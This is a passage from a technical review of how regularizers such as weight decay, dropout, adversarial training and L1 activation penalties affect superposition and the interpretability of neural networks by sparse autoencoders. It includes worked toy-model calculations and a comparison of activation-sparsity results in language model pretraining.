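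Some of the tasks are unreliable even for comparing SAEs. Chanin found that scores for targeted probe perturbation fell as SAEs trained for longer, at least when the test removed 50 or more latents. In his test of spurious correlation removal on synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends against using either task.

The other tasks can miss small differences. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the versions with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of a newer sparse probing test and one RAVEL score. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. The newer probing test was the most reliable of the tasks, probably in part because it uses 113 datasets instead of five. The effect of a mild regularizer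 may be no larger than the differences between these four versions, and comparing models adds noise from training the models themselves.

### Interpretability scores and random networks

Automated interpretability scores are a tempting summary because they seem to measure what regularizers are supposed to improve. A language model reads text that activates a latent and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. The SAE's score is the share of these predictions that are correct, averaged over a sample of latents.

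Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether such scores depend on what a model has learned. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and fitted TopK SAEs to several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of its weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance;
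- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding of every token it reads.

In the larger models, SAEs fitted to random networks scored about as well on interpretability as those fitted to the trained network. Only the version with noise for embeddings did clearly worse, scoring close to chance. Reconstruction measures followed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, though, random networks had lower interpretability scores.

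In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks", which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens. Unlike the interpretability score, this entropy distinguished the trained networks from the random ones.

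Random networks can have readable latents because their input already has some sparse structure. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse code $z$. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser, and they left open which explanation matters more for transformers.

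A regularizer that discourages a model from computing anything complicated could leave more of its activations tied to individual tokens, which might raise the interpretability score. The loss gap has a different weakness, since it is close to zero for a random network. Comparing models with the same task loss guards against both problems, although two models with the same average loss can still compute different things.

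Researchers can also run the random-network control on both models in a pair. They replace each model's weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, fit SAEs with the usual settings, and see how much of the regularized model's advantage remains. Any remaining advantage can't come from what the model learned, but it may come from the size of the weights, which many regularizers change. Heap and colleagues found that random networks that kept the trained weights' variance resembled the trained network more than the untrained network did, and they suggest that the size of the weights is the reason.

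A similar control randomizes the SAE instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real models while keeping either the dictionary directions or the encoder at or near their random starting values. These SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and explained 79% of the variance instead of 85%. If a regularizer improves the results as much for a random dictionary as for a trained one, it has made the activations easier to approximate, perhaps by confining them to fewer dimensions, but this would not show that the features are easier to find.

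Good reconstruction doesn't show that a model has become easier to decompose either. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one kind of SAE with a more elaborate encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

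Even a real improvement in interpretability scores may have little practical value. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability score with how well its latents could steer the model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that in a pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

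Another weakness is that the usual score gives every latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang found that in a typical SAE the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, account for about 8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. Latents with the largest shares of activation also tended to be less interpretable. A random sample of 100 latents will usually miss most of these high-share latents, so Zhang and Wang propose weighting each latent by its share of activation.

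### Pricing a loss increase in compute

A regularizer usually raises the model's loss a little, and it is hard to judge whether 0.02 nats is a lot. Gao and colleagues priced the harm done by an SAE in pretraining compute, and the same method works for the harm done by a regularizer. It relies on the regular way in which loss falls as training compute grows. *The Journey Matters* (2025), a paper on scaling laws for sparse models, uses the rule that for a model of fixed size the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A common version adds a constant $E$ for the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable:

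$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}.$$

The second term is the reducible loss. If a regularizer multiplies it by $r$, the model is as good as an ordinary one trained with a fraction

$$\frac{C'}{C} = r^{-1/a}$$

of the compute. Take $a = 0.05$ as an illustration. A 1% rise in reducible loss then gives $1.01^{-20} \approx 0.82$, which is equivalent to losing about 18% of the training compute. Small increases in loss are expensive because loss falls so slowly with compute.

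The result depends heavily on both $a$ and $E$. With $a = 0.1$, the same 1% rise would be equivalent to training with only about 9.5% less compute. Suppose that 1.00 of the ordinary model's 3.00 nats in the earlier example is irreducible. The increase to 3.02 is then 1% of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to 18% less compute at the earlier value of $a$. Someone who ignored $E$ would calculate a rise of 0.67% and get 12% instead. Researchers should therefore estimate $a$ and $E$ from ordinary models of the same kind, trained with different amounts of compute.

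The conversion also expresses a regularizer's drawbacks and benefits in the same units. In the example, the ordinary model has a loss of 3.20 with its SAE. Its reducible loss has risen by 10%, so it performs like a model trained with 15% of the compute. The regularized model has a loss of 3.10 with its SAE, equivalent to training with 38% of the compute. The developer gives up the equivalent of 18% of the compute, but a researcher using the SAE studies a much stronger model.

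The regularizer also uses computing time. If it makes each training step 30% more expensive, the developer pays for 1.3 ordinary runs and gets a model equivalent to 0.82 of an ordinary run, or about 63% of what the same money would otherwise buy.

### Common confounds

Several other differences between the models can look like an improvement in decomposability:

- **Unequal accuracy.** Matching on task loss is never exact. Measuring the loss gap in several ordinary models trained for different lengths of time shows how much of the improvement a small mismatch could explain.
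- **Dead latents.** Some latents never become active. If the same settings leave half the latents dead in one model's SAE and only a few in the other's, the comparison is really between dictionaries of different sizes. Researchers should count the live latents, and check whether the result holds when they tune the SAE separately for each model with equal effort.
- **Fewer features represented.** If a model has dropped its rare features, its loss gap and $F$ can both fall. Its loss on rare words, and classifiers trained on its activations to detect rare concepts, are more likely to reveal this than its average loss.
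- **Too few seeds.** Fitting more SAEs to one pair of models gives a more precise result for that pair but doesn't show whether another pair would agree. If a regularizer made no difference, three pairs out of three would still favor it one time in eight, and five out of five one time in 32.

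## Weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties in small models

Weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties on activations are the easiest regularizers to try, because the first two come with standard training software and the third takes about one line of code. Most of what researchers know about their effect on features comes from very small networks, and much of it from a toy model in which the features are known in advance.

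### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues designed their toy model to isolate the problem of squeezing many features through too few dimensions. The network receives the values of $m$ features as a vector $x$, compresses them into $d$ numbers, and tries to rebuild $x$ from those:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

The network uses column $w_i$ of $W$, the direction of feature $i$, both to write the feature into $h$ and to read it back out. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

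$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

A feature's importance represents how much a real task would depend on it. This model produced the pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

Two pressures determine which features the network keeps. If feature $i$ is active alone at strength 1, and the bias $b$ is zero, the loss is

$$I_i\big(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

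The term on the left falls to zero as the length of $w_i$ approaches one, so it favors representing the feature. The sum on the right penalizes interference. Because of the ReLU, a negative $w_i \cdot w_j$ adds nothing to this sum, which is why the trained networks often put two features in opposite directions. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

### Two features, one dimension and a penalty

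The loss above has no penalty on weights. Adding one to the smallest possible case shows how weight decay acts on superposition.

Suppose features A and B share one dimension. A has importance 1 and B has importance 0.5. Each is active with probability $p = 0.1$, independently of the other, and when active it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Keep the bias at zero and let each weight be either 0 or of length 1. Three arrangements are worth comparing:

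- **Neither feature, $W = (0, 0)$.** Both outputs are always zero. The mean square of an active feature is 1/3, so the error is $1.5 \times 0.1/3 = 0.05$.
- **A alone, $W = (1, 0)$.** The network rebuilds A perfectly and misses B, for an error of $0.5 \times 0.1/3 \approx 0.0167$.
- **An opposed pair, $W = (1, -1)$.** Now $h = x_A - x_B$, and the outputs are exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability 0.01. In that case the weaker feature disappears and the output for the stronger one is too low by the same amount. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is $\int_0^1 2t^2(1-t)\,dt = 1/6$. The total is $1.5 \times 0.01/6 = 0.0025$.

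Without a penalty the opposed pair wins easily. It would keep winning for any $p$ below 2/3. (Shi and colleagues compare two equally important features that are either off or at full strength, and there the pair wins only for $p$ below 1/2.) Now add $\gamma\lVert W\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty:

| Arrangement | Error | Penalty | Total at $\gamma = 0.01$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.02$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.04$ |
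|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 0.0025 | $2\gamma$ | **0.0225** | 0.0425 | 0.0825 |
| A alone | 0.0167 | $\gamma$ | 0.0267 | **0.0367** | 0.0567 |
| Neither | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | **0.0500** |

Keeping both A and B gives the lowest total when $\gamma$ is below about 0.014. Between 0.014 and about 0.033, keeping only A is best, and above 0.033, keeping neither is best. Superposition disappears above 0.014 only because the network no longer keeps B.

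In general, with $I$ as the importance of B, the network keeps the pair rather than A alone if

$$\gamma < \frac{I p}{3} - \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}.$$

The first fraction, here 0.0167, measures the benefit of representing B, and the second, here 0.0025, measures the harm from interference. If the network had a spare dimension for B, interference would vanish, but the penalty would still be $2\gamma$, because it depends on the lengths of the directions and not on the angles between them. The network would then drop B at $\gamma \approx 0.017$ instead of 0.014. So weight decay would remove B at nearly the same value of $\gamma$ whether or not B was in superposition.

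The formula also implies that rare and unimportant features disappear first, because a feature's worth is proportional to its importance times its frequency. At $\gamma = 0.005$, the network keeps both features if $p$ is 0.1 and neither if $p$ is 0.01.

The exact numbers depend on two simplifications, the lack of a trainable bias and the fixed length of each feature. With a trainable bias, the network can output the average value of a feature it has dropped, which moves the thresholds to about 0.013 and 0.031. If lengths can vary, a feature with a dimension to itself has a best squared length of $1 - 3\gamma/(2Ip)$, so it shrinks steadily as the penalty grows and disappears at twice the penalty that would remove a feature of fixed length.

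Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison without a penalty, varying sparsity and the importance of the extra feature. Both their formulas and their trained networks showed sharp boundaries between dropping the feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

### Weight decay as a dial

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control superposition in larger versions of the toy model. In one set of experiments, they gave the network between 10 and 100 dimensions and 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others. Positive weight decay shrank each feature's vector a little at every training step. Negative weight decay, which ordinary training does not use, pulled each vector towards length one.

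The setting changed the amount of superposition smoothly. At the negative end, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features, counting a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. At the positive end, it represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so most features were either clearly represented or clearly not. As we would expect from the two-feature case, many features dropped out at different values of the setting, which made the overall change smooth.

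Liu and colleagues then measured how the loss fell as they widened models with up to 10,240 features. They fitted $L \propto d^{-a}$, where a larger $a$ means that the loss falls faster with width.

When superposition was weak, nearly all the loss came from features that the network had left out. If it represents the $K$ most frequent features perfectly, the loss is

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i > K} p_i ,$$

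where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature in their data. How quickly extra width helps therefore depends on how many rare features are left. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and the network keeps one feature per dimension, then $a$ is about $\alpha - 1$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

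When superposition was strong, $a$ stayed close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. The network represented every feature, and its errors came from overlap between their directions. Directions spread out well in $d$ dimensions have squared overlaps of about $1/d$, and the loss shrinks in proportion. The exponent $a$ rose above 1, to about $2(\alpha - 1)$, only when frequencies fell off steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

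At the same width, models with more superposition also had lower loss. The two rates imply that avoiding superposition raises the loss by a larger factor as networks get wider. With $\alpha = 1.2$, making the network ten times wider cuts the loss to about a tenth under strong superposition and to about 63% under weak superposition, so the ratio between the two losses grows about sixfold. Liu and colleagues therefore propose *encouraging* superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, which is the opposite of what an interpretability researcher would want.

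The toy model may exaggerate how many features weight decay removes, since its only task is to reconstruct every feature. A language model may have less use for many of its rare features, and some of its loss comes from what its layers compute rather than from how much they can store. Still, anyone who uses weight decay to reduce superposition should expect the model to represent fewer features, and the toy results give no reason to think that larger models will lose fewer.

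### Dropout and redundant features

Dropout sets a random fraction of neurons to zero at each training step. This makes it risky to store a feature in a single neuron, though dropout doesn't penalize any quantity directly.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats each layer as a noisy communication channel. Let $C$ be the information a layer could carry without noise, and suppose dropout erases a fraction $D$ of the neurons in each of $N$ layers. If the code has no redundancy, more information is lost at every layer and only about $C(1-D)^N$ gets through. A code with enough redundancy can repair the damage at each layer and deliver about $C(1-D)$. With 20% dropout in five layers, the redundant code delivers about 80% of the original capacity, compared with 33% for the code without redundancy.

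A redundant network has to spread each feature over several neurons, so that the feature is still represented when some of them are erased. Unless the network has plenty of neurons, each one then has to represent parts of several features, which makes it polysemantic.

The evidence for redundancy is indirect. Marshall and Kirchner trained an image autoencoder on CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout and measured how quickly the variance of each layer's activations fell from one principal component to the next. It generally fell faster with more dropout, so a few directions carried more of the activity, as one would expect from a redundant code. In a separate test, a very deep network trained with dropout avoided the exponential loss of information from layer to layer. They argued that redundancy leads to polysemanticity but did not test this by counting polysemantic neurons.

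Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features, the entropy-based count of features in use, although one might expect it to increase superposition if it makes neurons polysemantic. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons on multi-task sparse parity, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%, and then fitted SAEs to the hidden layer. Each input in this task contains 12 data bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selects one group, and the network must classify the number of ones in that group as odd or even.

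The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout rose, by up to 50%. The fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

Both results can hold because neurons can become more polysemantic even as the layer represents fewer features. Take a layer with 64 neurons that represents 64 features, one in each neuron. Under dropout it might switch to 32 features, each spread over four neurons. The 64 neurons would then share 128 assignments, an average of two features per neuron. Every neuron could have become polysemantic while the number of features halved. The layer need not have any superposition, since 32 directions fit at right angles in 64 dimensions. An SAE also counts a feature once however many neurons it is spread over, as long as their activations rise and fall together.

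In Marshall and Kirchner's scheme, dropout also damages a superposition code that has no redundancy, because such a code uses all its capacity for features and has none left to repair the damage.

Bereska and colleagues propose much the same explanation, that redundancy uses up capacity and the network drops its less essential features to make room. They connect this to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which measures the fraction of a dimension that a network allocates to each feature and studies how features compete for the limited total capacity. Narrow networks are more sensitive, which fits this account.

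However, they did not test this explanation directly, and others are possible. Accuracy fell along with the number of effective features, so the networks may have learned less of the task. A change in activation scale could also have affected the count. Controlling for both would help, as would checking whether each SAE latent's direction spreads over more neurons as dropout increases.

If the explanation is right, dropout makes single neurons harder to interpret but makes the network easier for an SAE to fit. As with weight decay, the fit is easier because the network represents less.

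### Adversarial training can go either way

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, so that it learns to resist such changes. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these attacks, because an attacker can exploit the interference between features. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere.

Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers by training them against attacks of increasing strength and counting effective features in each layer. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was and how wide the network was:

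- **Difficulty.** With two classes of images, the number of effective features rose, to as much as twice the starting level. With ten classes it fell, by as much as 60%. It also tended to fall more on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) than on handwritten digits (MNIST), which are easier to classify.
- **Width.** Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features however many classes there were. Networks with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes.
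- **Depth.** In ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, early layers lost up to half their effective features while late layers grew to as much as four times their starting level. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the growth in late layers disappeared.

They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to prune features. Some of their results don't fit this explanation: in several cases mild adversarial training raised the number of effective features and stronger training lowered it, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

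Small experiments can mislead someone choosing a regularizer. A researcher who tried only the network with 8 neurons would conclude that adversarial training reduces the number of features, but at 512 neurons it increases it. A language model is very wide, but its task is also very hard, so it is difficult to guess which effect adversarial training would have.

### L1 penalties and accidental sharing

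An L1 penalty on activations should favor neurons that each respond to one feature, since it discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2023) found that some neurons can still end up with two unrelated features, even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features.

The toy model had no biases and at least as many neurons $d$ as features $m$. Each training input had exactly one active feature, with strength 1. The hidden activations for feature $i$ are then the entries of its direction $w_i$, so the L1 penalty acts directly on those entries.

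During training, two forces act on each entry $w_{ik}$, the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$. Leaving out a constant factor, the benefit of representing the feature pushes the entry up with strength $(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,|w_{ik}|$, which is proportional to its current size. The penalty pushes it down with a constant strength $\lambda$. The forces balance when

$$|w_{ik}| = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2}.$$

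Entries above this threshold grow and entries below it shrink. The threshold rises as the length of $w_i$ gets closer to one, so larger and larger entries fall below it and shrink away, until one neuron represents the whole feature. Usually this is the neuron that started with the largest weight.

Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and for any given pair this happens with probability $1/d$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them has to leave. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposed pair, which the ReLU at the output separates perfectly. Nothing in the loss then pushes them onto separate neurons. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

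$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2d} \approx \frac{m^2}{4d}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Adding width is an inefficient way to reduce sharing, since the network would need more than 16,000 neurons for its 256 features to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one.

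The researchers explained in reply to a comment that without the L1 penalty, every neuron in this model would have a nonzero weight for every feature, because nothing would tie features to individual neurons. With the penalty, most features get a neuron of their own and a minority share, so the penalty does not make otherwise monosemantic neurons polysemantic.

A stronger objection from the comments is that the two features on a shared neuron never appear together in training, so sharing causes no errors. If they sometimes occurred together, as in the two-feature case above, each joint appearance would cause an error, and training would tend to separate them. The commenter expected much less sharing in that case, and perhaps none. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They hadn't measured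 how the result changes when features occur together more often.

They also suggested repairing a shared neuron by copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and resuming training, in the hope that each copy would settle on one feature. They did not report trying this.

### Starting from a negative bias

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, also found that the outcome depends on where training starts, and used this to get neurons that respond mostly to one feature. In their main task, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features, of which eight are active on average, into 64 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a layer of usually 1,024 ReLU neurons and is trained to recover all 512 features. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more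 than 99.9% of its total response across tests that activated each feature alone.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but those trained with higher rates had many more monosemantic neurons. So at least in this task, a network can have more monosemantic neurons without a higher loss. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias works as a threshold, so the neuron activates when its feature is clearly present but not in response to weak interference from other features.

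Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every neuron with a bias of about $-1$. At first no neuron in the layer activates, so there is no gradient to train on. They applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly brought them back towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned it off for the second half of training. This decay controls how long the neurons' activation thresholds stay high, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments weight decay penalizes features. Slower decay gave more monosemantic neurons on harder tasks and when features were very rare.

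With this initialization, networks reached roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate the researchers tried, with about the same loss as before. About 65 polysemantic neurons always remained, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together they computed a rough linear reconstruction of the features.

The method has limits:

- **Width.** With 256 to 512 neurons, the negative start raised the loss slightly. With more neurons than features it lowered the loss, but wider layers need more compute. The researchers tried to save compute by removing connections at random, and the loss rose so much that ordinary layers were the better buy.
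- **Crowded inputs.** Monosemantic neurons became scarcer once more than about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions.
- **The task.** When the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, a negative start was not enough by itself. It also needed slow decay or a high learning rate.

Jermyn and colleagues compared their method with an L1 penalty on the neurons' activations. At its best strength, the penalty produced about as many monosemantic neurons as their method, with a slightly higher loss. A weaker penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a stronger one hurt performance.

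This result is more favorable to L1 than Lecomte and colleagues' collisions would suggest, probably because the neurons differ. In the collision model the hidden layer is linear, so one neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another feature with negative values. In Jermyn and colleagues' network, a ReLU erases each neuron's negative values, so two features cannot share a neuron in that way. The activation functions in a transformer's feedforward layers usually suppress most negative values too, so two features could share a neuron there without harm only if something else distinguished them, for example if they never occurred in the same context.

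Whether a negative bias could help an SAE depends on which layer the researcher wants to decompose. The 64 input numbers contain 512 features in superposition, and the bias only changes how the wider layer unpacks them. An SAE might be easier to fit to the wider layer, but fitting one to the 64 inputs would be as hard as before. In a transformer, the closest equivalent of those inputs is the residual stream.

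### Evidence from language models

None of these papers trained language models to compare different amounts of weight decay, dropout or adversarial training, or different starting biases. The two studies of L1 penalties used only toy models. Three of the papers took measurements from language models that others had already trained.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, while the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly $1/d$ for a model of width $d$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power law in width with exponent $0.91 \pm 0.04$.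 Both results match the toy model under strong superposition. These models reached strong superposition without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect the cross-entropy loss plays a part.

This is good evidence that the output matrices are in superposition, but tokens are not the features that SAEs are used to find in the middle of a model. It is also weak evidence about the effect of increasing weight decay, because the models differ in many other ways.

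Marshall and Kirchner found that variance falls off more slowly across principal components in GPT-2 XL than in their image networks with high dropout. This suggests less redundancy in GPT-2 XL, but the networks also differ in architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features in Pythia-70M and found the most in an early feedforward layer. The same method could be used to compare two language models that differ only in dropout, but that experiment is still missing. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call for similar work on how much performance a network loses when it avoids polysemantic neurons. Researchers have gone furthest with L1 penalties on activations, which they have used in pretraining language models.

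## Activation sparsity penalties in language model pretraining

Engineers have added L1 penalties on activations to language model pretraining, mainly to make the models run faster. If a neuron's activation is exactly zero, the computer can skip the weights that would multiply it. These experiments show how sparse the activations can become and how much performance the model loses as a result. There is much less evidence on whether sparsity makes the model easier to interpret.

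### The recipe

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on web text. They used the gated feed-forward layer found in most recent models, which calculates two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them:

$$h_g = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_g), \qquad h_u = xW_u, \qquad h = h_u \odot h_g, \qquad y = hW_d .$$

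The vector $x$ is the layer's input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $h$ contains the neurons' activations, and $y$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

The first step is to use ReLU for the gate $h_g$, where most recent models use a smoother function called SiLU. Whenever a neuron's gate input is negative, ReLU sets the gate to exactly zero, so the neuron's activation is zero too. The second step is to add the average size of the activations to the cross-entropy loss:

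$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{LMN}\sum_{l,m,n}\big|h^{(l)}_{mn}\big| ,$$

where $h^{(l)}_{mn}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $m$ in layer $l$, and the sum covers all $L$ layers, $M$ tokens and $N$ neurons per layer. Cetin and colleagues kept the learning rate, weight decay and other settings the same as for their ordinary models.

Anyone who reuses the published values of $\lambda$ should first check how the code averages the activations. The recommended value is $\lambda = 2\times10^{-5}$. If the average activation had size 1, the penalty in the formula would be 0.00002 nats, yet at this setting the model's cross-entropy rose by 0.042 nats, about two thousand times as much. Training minimizes the sum of the two, so it would be unlikely to raise cross-entropy that much to reduce such a small penalty. The code printed with the paper divides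 the summed activations by the number of tokens but not by the number of neurons. That would make the penalty 5,632 times larger than in the formula, which fits the results much better.

### How sparse the neurons become

The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 28 layers with 5,632 neurons each. Even without a penalty, only 911 neurons per layer were active on an average token, so 84% of activations were zero. At the recommended penalty strength, 29 were active and 99.5% of activations were zero. At five times that strength, less than one neuron per layer was active on average.

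Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% at the recommended setting. Cetin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as essentially nil up to $\lambda = 3\times10^{-5}$, but their detailed results show 44.8% accuracy at that value, a drop of about 1.5 points, so the safe range for $\lambda$ is narrow.

Larger models became sparser at the same $\lambda$. The average number of active neurons fell from 39 per layer in the smallest model to 24 in the largest, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points at any size.

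The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens. Pieces of web addresses such as "doi" and "nlm" activated few neurons, while the first tokens of a text and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Within a layer, the highest count for a single token was often more than ten times the average. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents would fit such a layer badly, because it would have too few for some tokens and too many for others.

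The penalty also left more than 30% of neurons dead, meaning they never activated in a batch of about a million tokens. Cetin and colleagues revived nearly all of them by repeatedly mixing a little random noise into their weights. The revived model still had 29 active neurons per layer, and its loss was almost the same, at 2.298 nats instead of 2.297. This suggests that the penalty raises the loss because so few neurons are active at once, not because some neurons die.

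The timing of the penalty mattered more. In most runs, activations became sparse within the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps. When the researchers trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then gradually increased the penalty to 15 times the recommended strength, 108 neurons per layer stayed active. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also ended up with different neurons depending on how training began.

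### Why the activation function matters

In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) found that adding an L1 penalty alone produced little sparsity and harmed the model more than their own method did at the same penalty strength. This seems at first to contradict the recipe above.

Model casting starts from a model pretrained with SiLU-type gates. It replaces SiLU with a function that equals SiLU for positive inputs and is zero for negative ones, then continues training with an L1 penalty on the gates. At each step, the penalty's strength rises by 3% if the activations are less sparse than the target and falls by about as much if they are sparser.

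The two sets of results are consistent when we account for the activation functions. The losses are comparable only within each study, because the studies used different training data.

| Study and model size | Activation function | L1 penalty | Zeros | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin, 1.5 billion | SiLU | No | None | 2.240 |
| Cetin, 1.5 billion | ReLU | No | 84% | 2.255 |
| Cetin, 1.5 billion | ReLU | Yes | 99.5% | 2.297 |
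| Lomeli, 0.81 billion | SiLU | No | None | 2.145 |
| Lomeli, 0.81 billion | SiLU, then ReLU | No | 76% | 2.159 |
| Lomeli, 0.81 billion | SiLU, then the new function | No | 69% | 2.153 |
| Lomeli, 0.81 billion | SiLU, then the new function | Yes | 89% | 2.160 |

In both studies, an activation function with exact zeros produced most of the sparsity, and the penalty increased it further. The runs with only an L1 penalty apparently kept SiLU, which would explain why they failed. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, so its output is zero only when its input is zero. Inputs of $-5$ and $-10$ give outputs of about $-0.033$ and $-0.0005$. An L1 penalty can make these values smaller, but Lomeli and colleagues counted only exact zeros.

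With SiLU, the penalty can even push a neuron's input in an unhelpful direction. SiLU's output is lowest, about $-0.28$, when its input is about $-1.3$. If the input is between $-1.3$ and 0, the penalty pushes it up towards 0, where a small change in the text is enough to activate the neuron. A ReLU gate outputs zero for all these inputs, so the penalty doesn't affect them.

Near-zero activations also affect an SAE. If 5,000 neurons each have an activation of $-0.033$, they form a vector of length about 2.3, which is longer than the vector formed by five neurons with activations of 1. An SAE would have to treat this vector as noise or use latents to represent it.

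Most current models therefore have no exact activation sparsity. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how much sparsity such models can tolerate. They set the smallest activations to zero and measured how many they could remove while the model kept 99% of its benchmark performance. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. Lomeli and colleagues cite a limit of at most 40% for an 8-billion-parameter model, well below the 89% they reached through training.

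Model casting also works on a model someone else has trained. Lomeli and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B and reached 89.5% zeros. The loss rose from 1.843 to 1.875 nats, and average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points. An interpretability researcher could therefore study the effect of sparsity without pretraining a new model.

### The cost in compute

The loss figures can be converted into training compute with the method described earlier. Lomeli and colleagues' ordinary models provide a rough exchange rate. Their 5.79-billion-parameter model used about 35 times as much compute as the 0.81-billion one, and its loss was 1.781 nats instead of 2.145. If the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the exponent is

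$$a = \frac{\ln(2.145/1.781)}{\ln 35} \approx 0.052 .$$

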